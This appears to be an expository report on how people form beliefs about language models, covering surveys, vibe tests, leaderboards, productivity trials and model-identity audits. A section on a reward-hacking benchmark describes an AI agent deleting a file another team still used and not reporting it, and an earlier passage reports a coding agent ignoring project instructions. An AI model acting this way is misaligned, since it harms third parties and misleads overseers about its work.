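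### Six misconceptions

Lin lists six widely repeated misconceptions about language models. Each is based on something true about a model that is mistaken for a complete description. Two of them combine opposite beliefs.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it encourages people to do |
|---|---|---|
| A language model is just autocomplete | Training begins with predicting the next piece of text | Dismiss what a product can do once it has tools |
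| It gives the average of the internet | Training teaches it which continuations are likely | Accept bland answers as inevitable instead of changing the request or settings |
| It just memorizes its training data | It can reproduce some passages word for word | Treat every answer as copied text, and overlook the cases where copying is a real risk |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Its numbers are fixed, but the product may store notes | Trust it to learn from chats, or design a product as if nothing carries over |
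| Its safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Assume that removing the training costs nothing, and ignore the values built into the model |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It performs many tasks well without a human-like mind | Treat it as a being with beliefs and rights, or write off its abilities |

The autocomplete theory fails when people use it to predict what a whole product can do. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The model still predicted text, but some of that text consisted of queries to the databases.

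Each of the two beliefs about memory is right about a different part of the product. Neither fully describes the current conversation, which the model can use only as long as it fits in the model's input. A user who thinks a chatbot learns from being corrected may believe she has fixed a fault for everyone and see no reason to report it. She is partly right, since companies may use conversation logs to train later models, but her correction does not fix the model other people are using today.

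The filter theory only partly explains the censorship in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose files anyone can download. The official app has filters that interrupt answers on politically sensitive subjects, but training also built some of the censorship into the model itself. The downloaded model therefore censors some answers too, which may surprise a person who attributes all the censorship to the app's filters. Other groups had to alter the model to reduce this censorship.

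This taxonomy is Lin's own and does not measure how common the misconceptions are. He finds traces of five of them in publishers' rules on AI, which shows that institutions repeat them but not how many people believe them. The last row depends on a disputed judgement about what counts as understanding, and Lin acknowledges that his framework cannot settle whether language models genuinely understand.

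### How common the beliefs are

The best figures on how people think chatbots produce answers come from an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research, weighted to represent the country. Respondents chose among four accounts of what an AI system does when it answers a question. The education researcher Punya Mishra analysed the public dataset in *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

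| What the AI is doing | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it has learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

Mishra counts only the second account as correct and worries that people who believe in the database will trust answers too much, though the survey didn't test whether they do. The database theory is wrong about the model, but many chatbots can search the web before they answer, and a user who has seen one list its links has some reason to think it looks things up. The account Mishra counts as correct is also close to the first of Lin's misconceptions. That account describes how a model generates text, but a user learns little from it about what a product with search and other tools can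 do.

Regular users did no better than everyone else. Only 27% of them chose the word-guessing explanation, and 44% chose the database. They could use a product often without learning how it worked, like the Facebook users who did not know about the filter after years of membership. Regular users did better, however, when the survey asked how AI learns to write. Across all respondents, 39% knew that it reads huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules for it.

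Only 51% knew that "hallucination" means an AI system making things up. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Some of those who answered wrongly may know that chatbots invent facts but not know the term. Multiple-choice questions also make people pick an explanation even if they have never thought about the matter, so many of the 45% who chose the database may have been guessing.

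These figures may be out of date. About 30% of the respondents used chatbots at least sometimes. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 49% used them. The two surveys may have defined use differently, but if use has grown, the newer users could well hold different beliefs.

Fewer figures exist on how many people see a mind in a chatbot. In a January 2025 survey of 500 US users of language models by Imagining the Digital Future (2025), 11% reported that the model they used seemed to express sadness, though they may not have thought it felt any. *From tools to thieves* found that the public's metaphors for AI were becoming warmer and more human-like over time, while those suggesting competence were declining. Among the capacities Chen and colleagues measured in both of their samples, ratings of cognitive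 abilities similarly fell from 5.58 to 5.22 in nine months, while ratings of emotional ones barely changed.

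## How developers form beliefs about which model is better at what

Developers often use several AI models for the same kind of work, so many of their folk theories are comparisons, such as the belief that one model is careful and another cuts corners. gentic.news' *Principal Engineer* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, describes how one experienced engineer reached such a belief. After 100 hours with Claude Code, the engineer likened it to a senior developer on a deadline, saying that it patched problems when the underlying code needed reworking and ignored the project's written instructions in almost every session. After 20 hours with Codex, it seemed slower and more deliberate to the engineer.

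The engineer had plenty of chances to see Claude Code ignore instructions. The evidence for a contrast with Codex is weaker, because it comes from a fifth of the hours and the engineer may have used the two tools for different tasks. Claude Code's haste could also come from its harness rather than its model. The article's headline leaves out the hours, so a developer who reads only the headline forms a belief about the two products without the evidence needed to judge how far to trust it.

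### What people do in a vibe test

In a vibe test, a person informally tries a model on their own prompts and judges it by personal impression. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied the practice by surveying 51 volunteers recruited on social media and collecting 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. Nearly everyone in the survey had a technical background, and 82% said they had vibe-tested a model.

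| What people typically do in a vibe test | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Try tasks from their own work | 73.5% |
| Compare answers from different models | 65.3% |
| Check tone, style or personality | 49.0% |
| Give vague instructions to see how the model copes | 44.9% |
| Use a small set of personal test prompts | 38.8% |
| Run the same prompt again | 38.8% |

When judging answers, 92% of the developers surveyed care most about correctness, 59% about clarity, 41% about fit with their own way of working, and only 20% about consistency (they could choose several).

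Few people test new models the same way each time. About half improvise, and 10% keep a consistent set of prompts. In answer to a separate question, 18% said they have a "golden prompt", a single test they always use to evaluate a new model. Someone who gives each new model different tasks can't easily tell whether the model is better or the tasks were easier.

Many respondents distrusted benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which companies publish scores. Of those who answered, 86% had found a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested, but one surprise in years of use is enough for a "yes". When asked to rate from 1 to 7 how closely their impressions match published scores, half chose 5 or 6. Most respondents (82%) had vibe-tested a model, but that figure is a poor guide to developers in general because a survey about vibe-testing attracts people who do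 it.

Itzhak and colleagues used two language models, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to pick out the individual tests in the public comparisons, then checked the results by hand. They sorted what they found into choices about the request, such as how vague it is and who the answer is for, and qualities that people judge in the answer. These qualities include correctness, how tiring the answer is to read, whether the model resists instructions, and whether it feels human. Two people can run the same prompt and disagree about which model did better because they weigh these qualities differently. A word like "careful" probably covers several of them.

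### A vibe test that can be repeated

Itzhak and colleagues then automated the practice for coding. They described four imaginary programmers, ranging from beginner to advanced. A language model turned each description into a profile of what that person asks for and values, and rewrote standard coding problems in that person's voice. Two models answered each problem. If only one model's code passed the problem's tests, that model won. Otherwise, language models compared the answers from the programmer's point of view. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything personal.

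The table shows how often GPT-5.1 won against two other OpenAI models, the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B and the older GPT-4o.

| Opponent and wording | Beginner | Intermediate | AI researcher | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, original wording | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, neutral rewording | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, personal wording | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, original wording | 9% | 16% | 63% | 88% |
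| GPT-4o, neutral rewording | 8% | 19% | 70% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, personal wording | 94% | 77% | 97% | 82% |

GPT-5.1 tends to answer briefly, while GPT-OSS-20B explains at length like a tutor. The original problems didn't indicate that a beginner was asking, so GPT-OSS-20B's longer answers suited beginners better. GPT-5.1 usually won once the wording showed that the user was a beginner. Two beginners could therefore try the same models on the same problem and form opposite beliefs, if one only pasted in the problem and the other also explained who she was. The effect was large between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, but slight between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.

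The evidence for these reversals has a serious gap. Two of the three judges, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, were also among the models being compared. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the judgements and agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original wording, but agreement on the personal wording was low and inconclusive. The personal versions also changed the length, context and requested style at the same time. The experiment shows that wording can change the automated verdict, but it does not show how often real users would change their minds.

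### What ten tasks can detect

Chance is another problem for a short trial. Suppose that model A succeeds on 70% of a developer's tasks and model B on 80%. The usual formula for the number of tasks each model needs is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)]}{(p_B - p_A)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none (5% significance), and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). With these success rates,

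$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.2)}{0.1^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.37}{0.01} \approx 290$$

The developer would need about 290 tasks per model. If she tries ten on each, A may well score at least as high as B. She can calculate how likely this is by multiplying the probability of each score A could get by the probability that B scores no higher, then adding the results.

| Tasks A solves | Probability | Probability that B solves no more | Product |
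|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 15.0% | 3.3% or less | 0.4% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 12.1% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 26.7% | 32.2% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 23.3% | 62.4% | 14.6% |
| 9 | 12.1% | 89.3% | 10.8% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Total | | | 39.6% |

The worse model does at least as well as the better one in about 40% of trials, winning about 22% and tying about 18%.

Giving models A and B the same tasks can help, because an easy or hard task then affects both. In the best case, where B solves everything A solves plus another 10% of all the tasks, about 80 tasks are enough to tell that B is better, which is still far more than most people would try in an afternoon.

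Ten tasks are enough to reveal large differences. If one model succeeds on 30% of tasks and another on 90%, the weaker one will match or beat the stronger less than 1% of the time. A developer can also quickly notice that one model's answers are nearly always longer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) contains both a clear result and an unclear one. Developers compared programs from three models and rated GPT-4.1's the worst, and it also scored lowest on the automated tests. DeepSeek's program scored highest on the tests, but six developers would rather have worked with Claude's and four with DeepSeek's. Ten coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about three times in four, so the vote is no evidence that developers and tests disagree.

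Someone who uses a model every day for months completes hundreds of tasks with it. But she probably does not keep count, and she may remember the most annoying failures rather than a fair sample.

### Colleagues and leaderboards

Developers also pick up beliefs about models from one another. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, which are public tables that rank models by benchmark scores or people's votes. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. One attributed 90% of their usage to recommendations. Another had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab.

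Seven of the eight also relied heavily on trying models themselves. They trusted peers more than independent testers, and independent testers more than the companies selling the models. Several waited for others to adopt a new model before trying it, and once they found one that was good enough, they tended to keep it across projects. These habits save time, but they can make a belief look better supported than it is. Five colleagues who recommend the same model may all be repeating one person's ten-task trial, possibly of a version the company has since replaced.

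Only three of the eight people Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed described using a leaderboard to narrow their choice. That is weaker support than needed for the paradox the researchers emphasize, that all eight distrusted rankings but still used them as a rough guide. All eight preferred rankings based on votes to those based on fixed tests, but the interviewer had shown them examples of each kind, so some were judging something they had barely known about.

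Eight interviews can show that a way of choosing exists but not how common it is. The sample was not random, since all eight participants were recruited through one Canadian university, partly through referrals from other participants, which may favour people who swap advice. Even in a random sample of researchers, "seven of eight" would be consistent with a true share of 47% to almost 100%, and "five of eight" with about 25% to 90%. One researcher did all the interviewing and analysis, and nobody observed how participants actually chose.

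A larger set of interviews supports the finding about leaderboards, though not the one about peers. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work for the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, managers and policymakers. Even the technically skilled interviewees found leaderboards hard to use and struggled to say what a score meant for their own project. Some said raw scores would tempt them to pick the top-ranked model even when a lower-ranked one would do the job equally well.

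### The case for informal testing

The best argument for a vibe test is that it tries the model on a person's own work. A score based on thousands of short programming puzzles may be precise, but it doesn't measure how well a model handles the twenty-year-old payroll software that a particular developer maintains. She can get a rough idea of that by trying the model on ten of her own tasks. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 61% of those who answered said that benchmarks fail to measure fit with their workflow.

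Private tests are also harder to game. Seven of the eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed recognized that companies can tune a model to do well on fixed tests. Rankings by vote have problems too. In one such ranking, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that differed substantially from the one it released. Published scores can also be hard to check. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, had trouble reproducing benchmark results, though only 12 of the 662 discussions it covers concerned benchmarks.

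A person may also notice something nobody thought to measure, as some of OpenAI's testers did in 2025 when an update to GPT-4o felt slightly off.

A team can test tools on its own work and still score the results, though a small trial remains subject to chance. *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools* (Orosz, 2026) describes how five engineers at the travel company WeTravel scored about 100 comments from AI code review tools. They rated the comments from −3 to +3 on five qualities and concluded that none of the tools suited their code. A financial company had three tools review the same kind of work and scored about 450 comments. Its engineers judged Cursor the most precise and Claude the most balanced. These scores are still personal judgements, but other people can examine and dispute them.

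### From a belief to a choice

In small companies, developers' impressions can decide which tool the team uses. Orosz reports that a logistics startup with five engineers tries a new tool for two weeks and then asks how everyone feels about it. The team dropped one AI code reviewer after the developers lost trust in it and began ignoring its suggestions. They came to like its replacement within days. The developers also show each other their setups at weekly meetings, so the whole team can quickly come to believe what one person has found.

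Larger companies also consider price, security checks and existing contracts. But an engineering leader at a company of 2,000 people still starts with recommendations from friends elsewhere and posts on Twitter, Reddit and Hacker News. Only tools that pass this stage go into a trial, where they have to improve something the company measures. Which tools the company tests therefore depends partly on beliefs picked up from others.

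About one in eight software engineers surveyed for The Pixel Pioneers' *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) use whatever model their company has set. Orosz describes a European software company that gave its developers Microsoft's Copilot, probably because it was already a Microsoft customer. The default model was ten months old, and many developers did not know whether they could change it. The tool seemed unimpressive, so fewer people used it, which made it harder to justify paying for something better. Developers there could easily conclude that Copilot is poor after trying only one old model in it.

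Orosz also found products that one company loved and another hated. Differences in their work, their settings, or their luck during a two-week trial could explain this. How developers form beliefs about models is a separate question from whether those beliefs are true.

### Why measurements often lead to no action

Teams that build products on a language model have to keep testing after they choose one. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who work on such products and found that teams combine several kinds of evidence. Seventeen people described collecting user feedback, 15 worked with subject-matter experts, 13 used automated tests and 12 did vibe checks.

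Developers' informal impressions and structured tests often influence each other. One data scientist who works on tools for law enforcement first tries prompts by hand to learn what to look for, then generates many answers with different models and settings, and finally asks users to rate them. A designer of a creative writing assistant used a large spreadsheet to score each line of dialogue out of ten, based on whether it sounded like the character in her head, though she acknowledged that the scoring came down to vibes.

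User feedback can overturn a team's judgement. A researcher who works on voice systems for cars recalled a model doing something only roughly related to what a person had asked for. The engineers called it a bug, but the person was delighted. Simple ratings leave out such details. An interviewee who works on legal research pointed out that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of many possible mistakes the user found.

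Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, which van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. Some results were too vague to act on. A young Black woman who tested one team's chatbot found it patronizing, which the team had not noticed. The team accepted her criticism but could not tell from it whether to change the instructions, the length of the answers or the whole flow of the conversation.

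Other results were exact but did not show the cause of a problem. A product might search a set of documents, rank what it finds and pass the best passages to a model with a prompt. If the answers score 4.6 out of 10, the problem could be in any of these parts or in how they work together. One interviewee described having to build a separate set of tests just to find a likely cause.

Van der Maden and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the nature of language models, but some of their examples have more to do with management. One interviewee's team scored how well its chatbot's answers were grounded in documents customers had provided. When she asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product if scores were bad, the only answer she got was a promise to watch the trend. Better diagnosis would not help a team that has never decided which results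 it would act on. Another interviewee said that when problems come to light late, companies release the product anyway.

The researchers also defend vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to systems whose answers vary and often have no single correct version, whereas earlier studies treated heavy reliance on manual testing as a problem to overcome. The defence is partly convincing, since somebody has to notice that a chatbot is patronizing before anyone can measure it. But a method can be necessary and still unreliable, and one interviewee called their own approach "not at all scientific". The interviews also date from early 2025 and rely on people's own accounts of what they did rather than observation.

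When a result does not point to a cause, a team must rely on its existing beliefs to decide which part to fix first. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend writing down in advance how each part is likely to fail and what the team could adjust, then changing one thing at a time and recording the effect so that the team can check its beliefs. They based this advice on earlier research and on teams that had made some progress, but have not tested whether it solves this problem.

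## How accurate beliefs about models are

People's beliefs about a model can be right in one respect and wrong in another. A developer may pick the better of two models and still overestimate how much time it saves her, or notice that its answers have changed and be wrong about why. There are therefore four separate questions: whether people can predict a model's failures, judge how much it helps them, rank it against others, and tell when it has changed.

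### Predicting where a model will fail

Nobody can try a model on every question before relying on it, so people generalize from a few answers. A business owner who has seen a model summarize meeting notes well might let it reply to clients too. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern in such inferences the human generalization function and write it as

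$$b(x \mid x', f)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x'$ is a question the person has seen it answer, and $x$ is a question she has not. The function gives her probability that the model will answer $x$ correctly.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 examples in which participants judged how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their judgement. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. Most random pairs of questions produced no revisions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to produce them.

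The revisions followed a pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether a person would revise their judgement. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one pair that did not, BERT scored the first higher about 81% of the time. It also predicted more revisions after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% against 32%). People seem to reason about a model as they might about a student, assuming that one who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one, but learning little when the student passes the easy one.

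Language models often fail questions that people expect them to get right after seeing them answer a related one correctly. The largest Llama 2 model worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one puzzle but lost track in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, seeing the correct answer had made participants more confident that the model would get the other question right.

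A more capable model can do worse on the work people choose for it. Suppose model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. B does at least as well as A on any fixed exam. A user who tries both sees A fail at calculus, so she gives it only arithmetic. She sees B solve a multivariable problem and assumes it can do all three subjects. If she gives B 100 questions on each subject, it gets 100 of the 300 wrong, whereas A makes no mistakes on the 100 arithmetic questions she gives it.

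B also gives her 200 right answers to A's 100, so whether she is worse off depends on how much a mistake costs. Vafa and colleagues built that cost into their score for each question:

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here, $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and $b$ is the person's confidence that the answer will be correct. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and $\alpha$ sets how much wrong answers count relative to right ones. A person should use the model only when her confidence is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This threshold is 50% if mistakes count as much as right answers ($\alpha = 1$) and 99% if they count 99 times as much.

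The table shows the average scores of four of the eight models, adjusted to run from 0 to 1. Higher is better.

| Threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest at the 50% and 90% thresholds and lowest at 99%. This reversal is the paper's best-known result, but the best and worst models differed by only 0.013 at 99%, and each model's scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The scores also rely on BERT's estimates of people's beliefs, not on observations of people choosing work for GPT-4.

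The evidence looks stronger that people were too confident about the questions models failed and had little sense of which ones those were. At the 99% setting, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model gets wrong. A score of about 0.38 means that people would, on average, have given the model roughly a 62% chance of getting those questions right. This held for all eight models, weak and strong.

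These results come from models that are now several generations old, and the participants judged an unnamed system after seeing a single answer. People who have used one product for a year may generalize differently. Hong and Roth's 2026 test of prediction is more recent but also used older models.

### Judging how much a model helps

Researchers can check beliefs about how much AI helps by timing people with and without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial at METR, which studies what AI models can do, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

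Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. After the trial, they still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

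The measured times came from the developers' own records, so they probably knew roughly how long each task had taken. They misjudged how long it would have taken otherwise, which they never observed because they did each task only once.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, but even the lower end is inconsistent with a 20% time saving. Experts who read a detailed description of the trial did no better: economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

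People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) contrasts METR's trial with an earlier one of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. In the Copilot trial, freelance developers all built the same simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%.

| Who made the estimate | Estimated effect of AI | Measured effect |
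|---|---|---|
| METR's developers, before the work | 24% less time | 19% more time |
| METR's developers, after the work | 20% less time | 19% more time |
| Economists | 39% less time | 19% more time |
| Machine learning experts | 38% less time | 19% more time |
| Copilot users, after the work | About 35% more productive | 56% faster |

Lobentanzer attributes the difference between the trials to the kind of work, because a small, self-contained program suits an AI tool better than a million lines of code that the developer already knows well. That may explain why one group gained and the other lost, but it doesn't explain why their estimates were so alike. Every figure in the second column lies between 20% and 39%. People may have been reporting a general belief that AI helps a fair amount, regardless of the actual effect. Two trials with different tools and participants are weak evidence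 for this.

Lobentanzer describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI "scribes", which listen to appointments and draft the notes. The software saved a little time on average, and 86.5% of the physicians thought they were spending less time on notes. But those who thought they had saved time were no more likely than the others to have done so. A survey of these physicians would have correctly suggested that the software saved time overall, but it could not have identified which of them it had helped.

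### What happened when METR measured again

Both coding trials used tools that are now old. METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 others, but the developers' beliefs interfered with the measurement. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that more people were refusing to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

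The data therefore lacked many of the people and tasks that developers expected AI to help most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some people for reasons unrelated to AI. The original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably saved developers more time than estimated but calls the data very weak evidence of how much.

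Developers may have some idea of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, against 6% across all tasks. The developers made those forecasts before they knew whether they could use AI. The difference of six percentage points is only weak evidence because METR's confidence intervals are wide.

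METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. Both estimates can be true, because a researcher who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a week has worked much faster even if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

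METR had reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the trial may have corrected their estimates or pushed them too low, or their work may suit AI less well. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

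Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when the trial that found a slowdown was running. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the survey covered different people doing different work and asked about value rather than time. But its respondents were recalling the gain a year later, after considerable experience with better models.

When everyone is given the same task, participants can't hold back tasks they would hate to do without AI. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that adjusts a trained model. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour result, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it didn't measure how much either helps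 compared with working without AI. Comparing the models is more useful to a developer deciding whether to switch, though the pilot covered only one task.

### Ranking models by how often they cheat

People rank models on speed and other qualities. For example, developers call some models careful and accuse others of cutting corners. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published figures relevant to these beliefs. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of 20 models for "reward hacking", in which an AI system cheats to complete a task. Each model's score is its average rate of cheating across 25 scenarios.

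*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which a model had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The model deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with others from Faisal and from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report.

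| Model | Company | Average rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A general belief about a company's models is accurate for some companies but not others. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates, so a developer who expected them to cheat less than most would have been right. The belief that Google's models cheat is much less accurate. A developer who formed it from using Gemini 3.8 Flash would expect far too much cheating from Gemini 4 Neon, which cheats about an eighth as often. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a developer who trusts Flash after good experiences with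 Neon will check its work too little.

She would also struggle to learn the rates from her own work. If Neon cheated on 8% of her tasks, she would have a 43% chance of seeing no cheating in ten of them, even if she recognized every case. She would often miss cases, as in the storage example, where the user got the free space she asked for and only the other team would have noticed what was missing.

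A developer's work may also differ from the test. An average of 8% could come from a model that cheats occasionally in every scenario, or from one that always cheats in two of the 25 and never in the rest. Gray Swan tested models, not developers' opinions, so its figures show how wrong a belief about a company could be, but not how many developers hold a mistaken belief. To measure that, researchers could ask developers to rank the models before showing them the results.

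### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Users can also be unsure whether they are using the same model as last month. In the spring and summer of 2023, many people complained that OpenAI's GPT-4 had become lazier or less clever. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, denied on Twitter that the company had made it dumber. He suggested that people who use a model more heavily start to notice faults they had missed before, but he offered no test of this theory about users.

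In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many users took these results as proof that they had been right to think GPT-4 was getting worse.

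The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that neither result showed a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime. They reported that the March version classified nearly every number as prime and the June version classified nearly every number as not prime, so a test using only numbers that weren't prime would have shown a huge improvement. The programming result reflected formatting more than ability. The June version had begun to surround its code with marks that chat software uses to display code neatly. The researchers ran the whole answer, including the marks, so a correct program could fail.

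Zaharia and his co-authors later added numbers that were not prime, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The criticism therefore did not invalidate the whole result. Many people had concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable in general, but neither test could show this.

Everyone in the dispute who tested GPT-4 found that its behaviour had changed. A developer whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have been right to complain that the software had suddenly stopped working, but wrong to say that the model could no longer write code. "It got worse" could mean either, and an engineer would look for a different fault in each case.

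### Testing whether the model is the same

Outsiders now have better tools for checking which model they are using. One is a statistical test of whether answers from the service being checked differ from those of a trusted copy of the model by more than chance would explain. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) describes a test of this type called Model Equality Testing. Its creators checked 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the files Meta had released.

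When a test finds a difference, the provider may have compressed the model to save money, changed a setting or added hidden instructions, rather than swapped the model. In research that Parikh cites, hidden instructions led Model Equality Testing to reject genuine models 67% of the time, and another test did so 53% of the time. These tests can detect a change, but they can't always distinguish a change in the model from a change in its harness.

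Parikh's own method has the narrower aim of identifying which of many known models is answering. It uses everyday requests such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet", with an instruction to reply in one word. Most models favour the same few answers, but each also has some distinctive ones. For example, when most models name lavender as a smell, one may repeatedly answer "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground.

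Parikh collected such answers from 94 models to build a profile of each. To identify an unknown model, the method gives every candidate $m$ a score, adding up over the answers received:

$$\text{score}(m) = \sum \log \frac{n + 0.1}{N + 0.1V}$$

For each answer, $n$ is the number of times model $m$ gave it in its profile, and $N$ is the total number of answers to the same question in that profile. $V$ is the number of different answers to the question across all the models, plus one. The candidate with the highest score wins. The added 0.1 keeps a single unfamiliar answer from ruling out a model.

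Suppose that $N$ is 8 and $V$ is 10, and an unknown model answers "petrichor". A candidate that gave this answer seven times gets $7.1/9$, or about 0.79. A candidate that never gave it gets $0.1/9$, or about 0.011. This one answer multiplies the odds of the first candidate over the second by 71. Most answers shift the odds much less, but the evidence soon adds up.

| Questions asked once each | Correct model identified |
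|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% |
| 10 | 54.5% |
| 20 | 78.2% |
| 40 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98.4% |

Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. Placing instructions before the questions lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, so the method still works after some changes to the harness.

Parikh then audited 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that run AI models. Each endpoint is one company's offer of a particular model. Ninety-two gave answers that matched the model they claimed to offer, and four did not.

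| Model the endpoint claimed | Closest match in the audit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Google's model under the name of Meta's |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | The claimed model with its reasoning turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | Unresolved, perhaps a newer release or the effect of added text |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | Unresolved, and the closest match changed on later runs |

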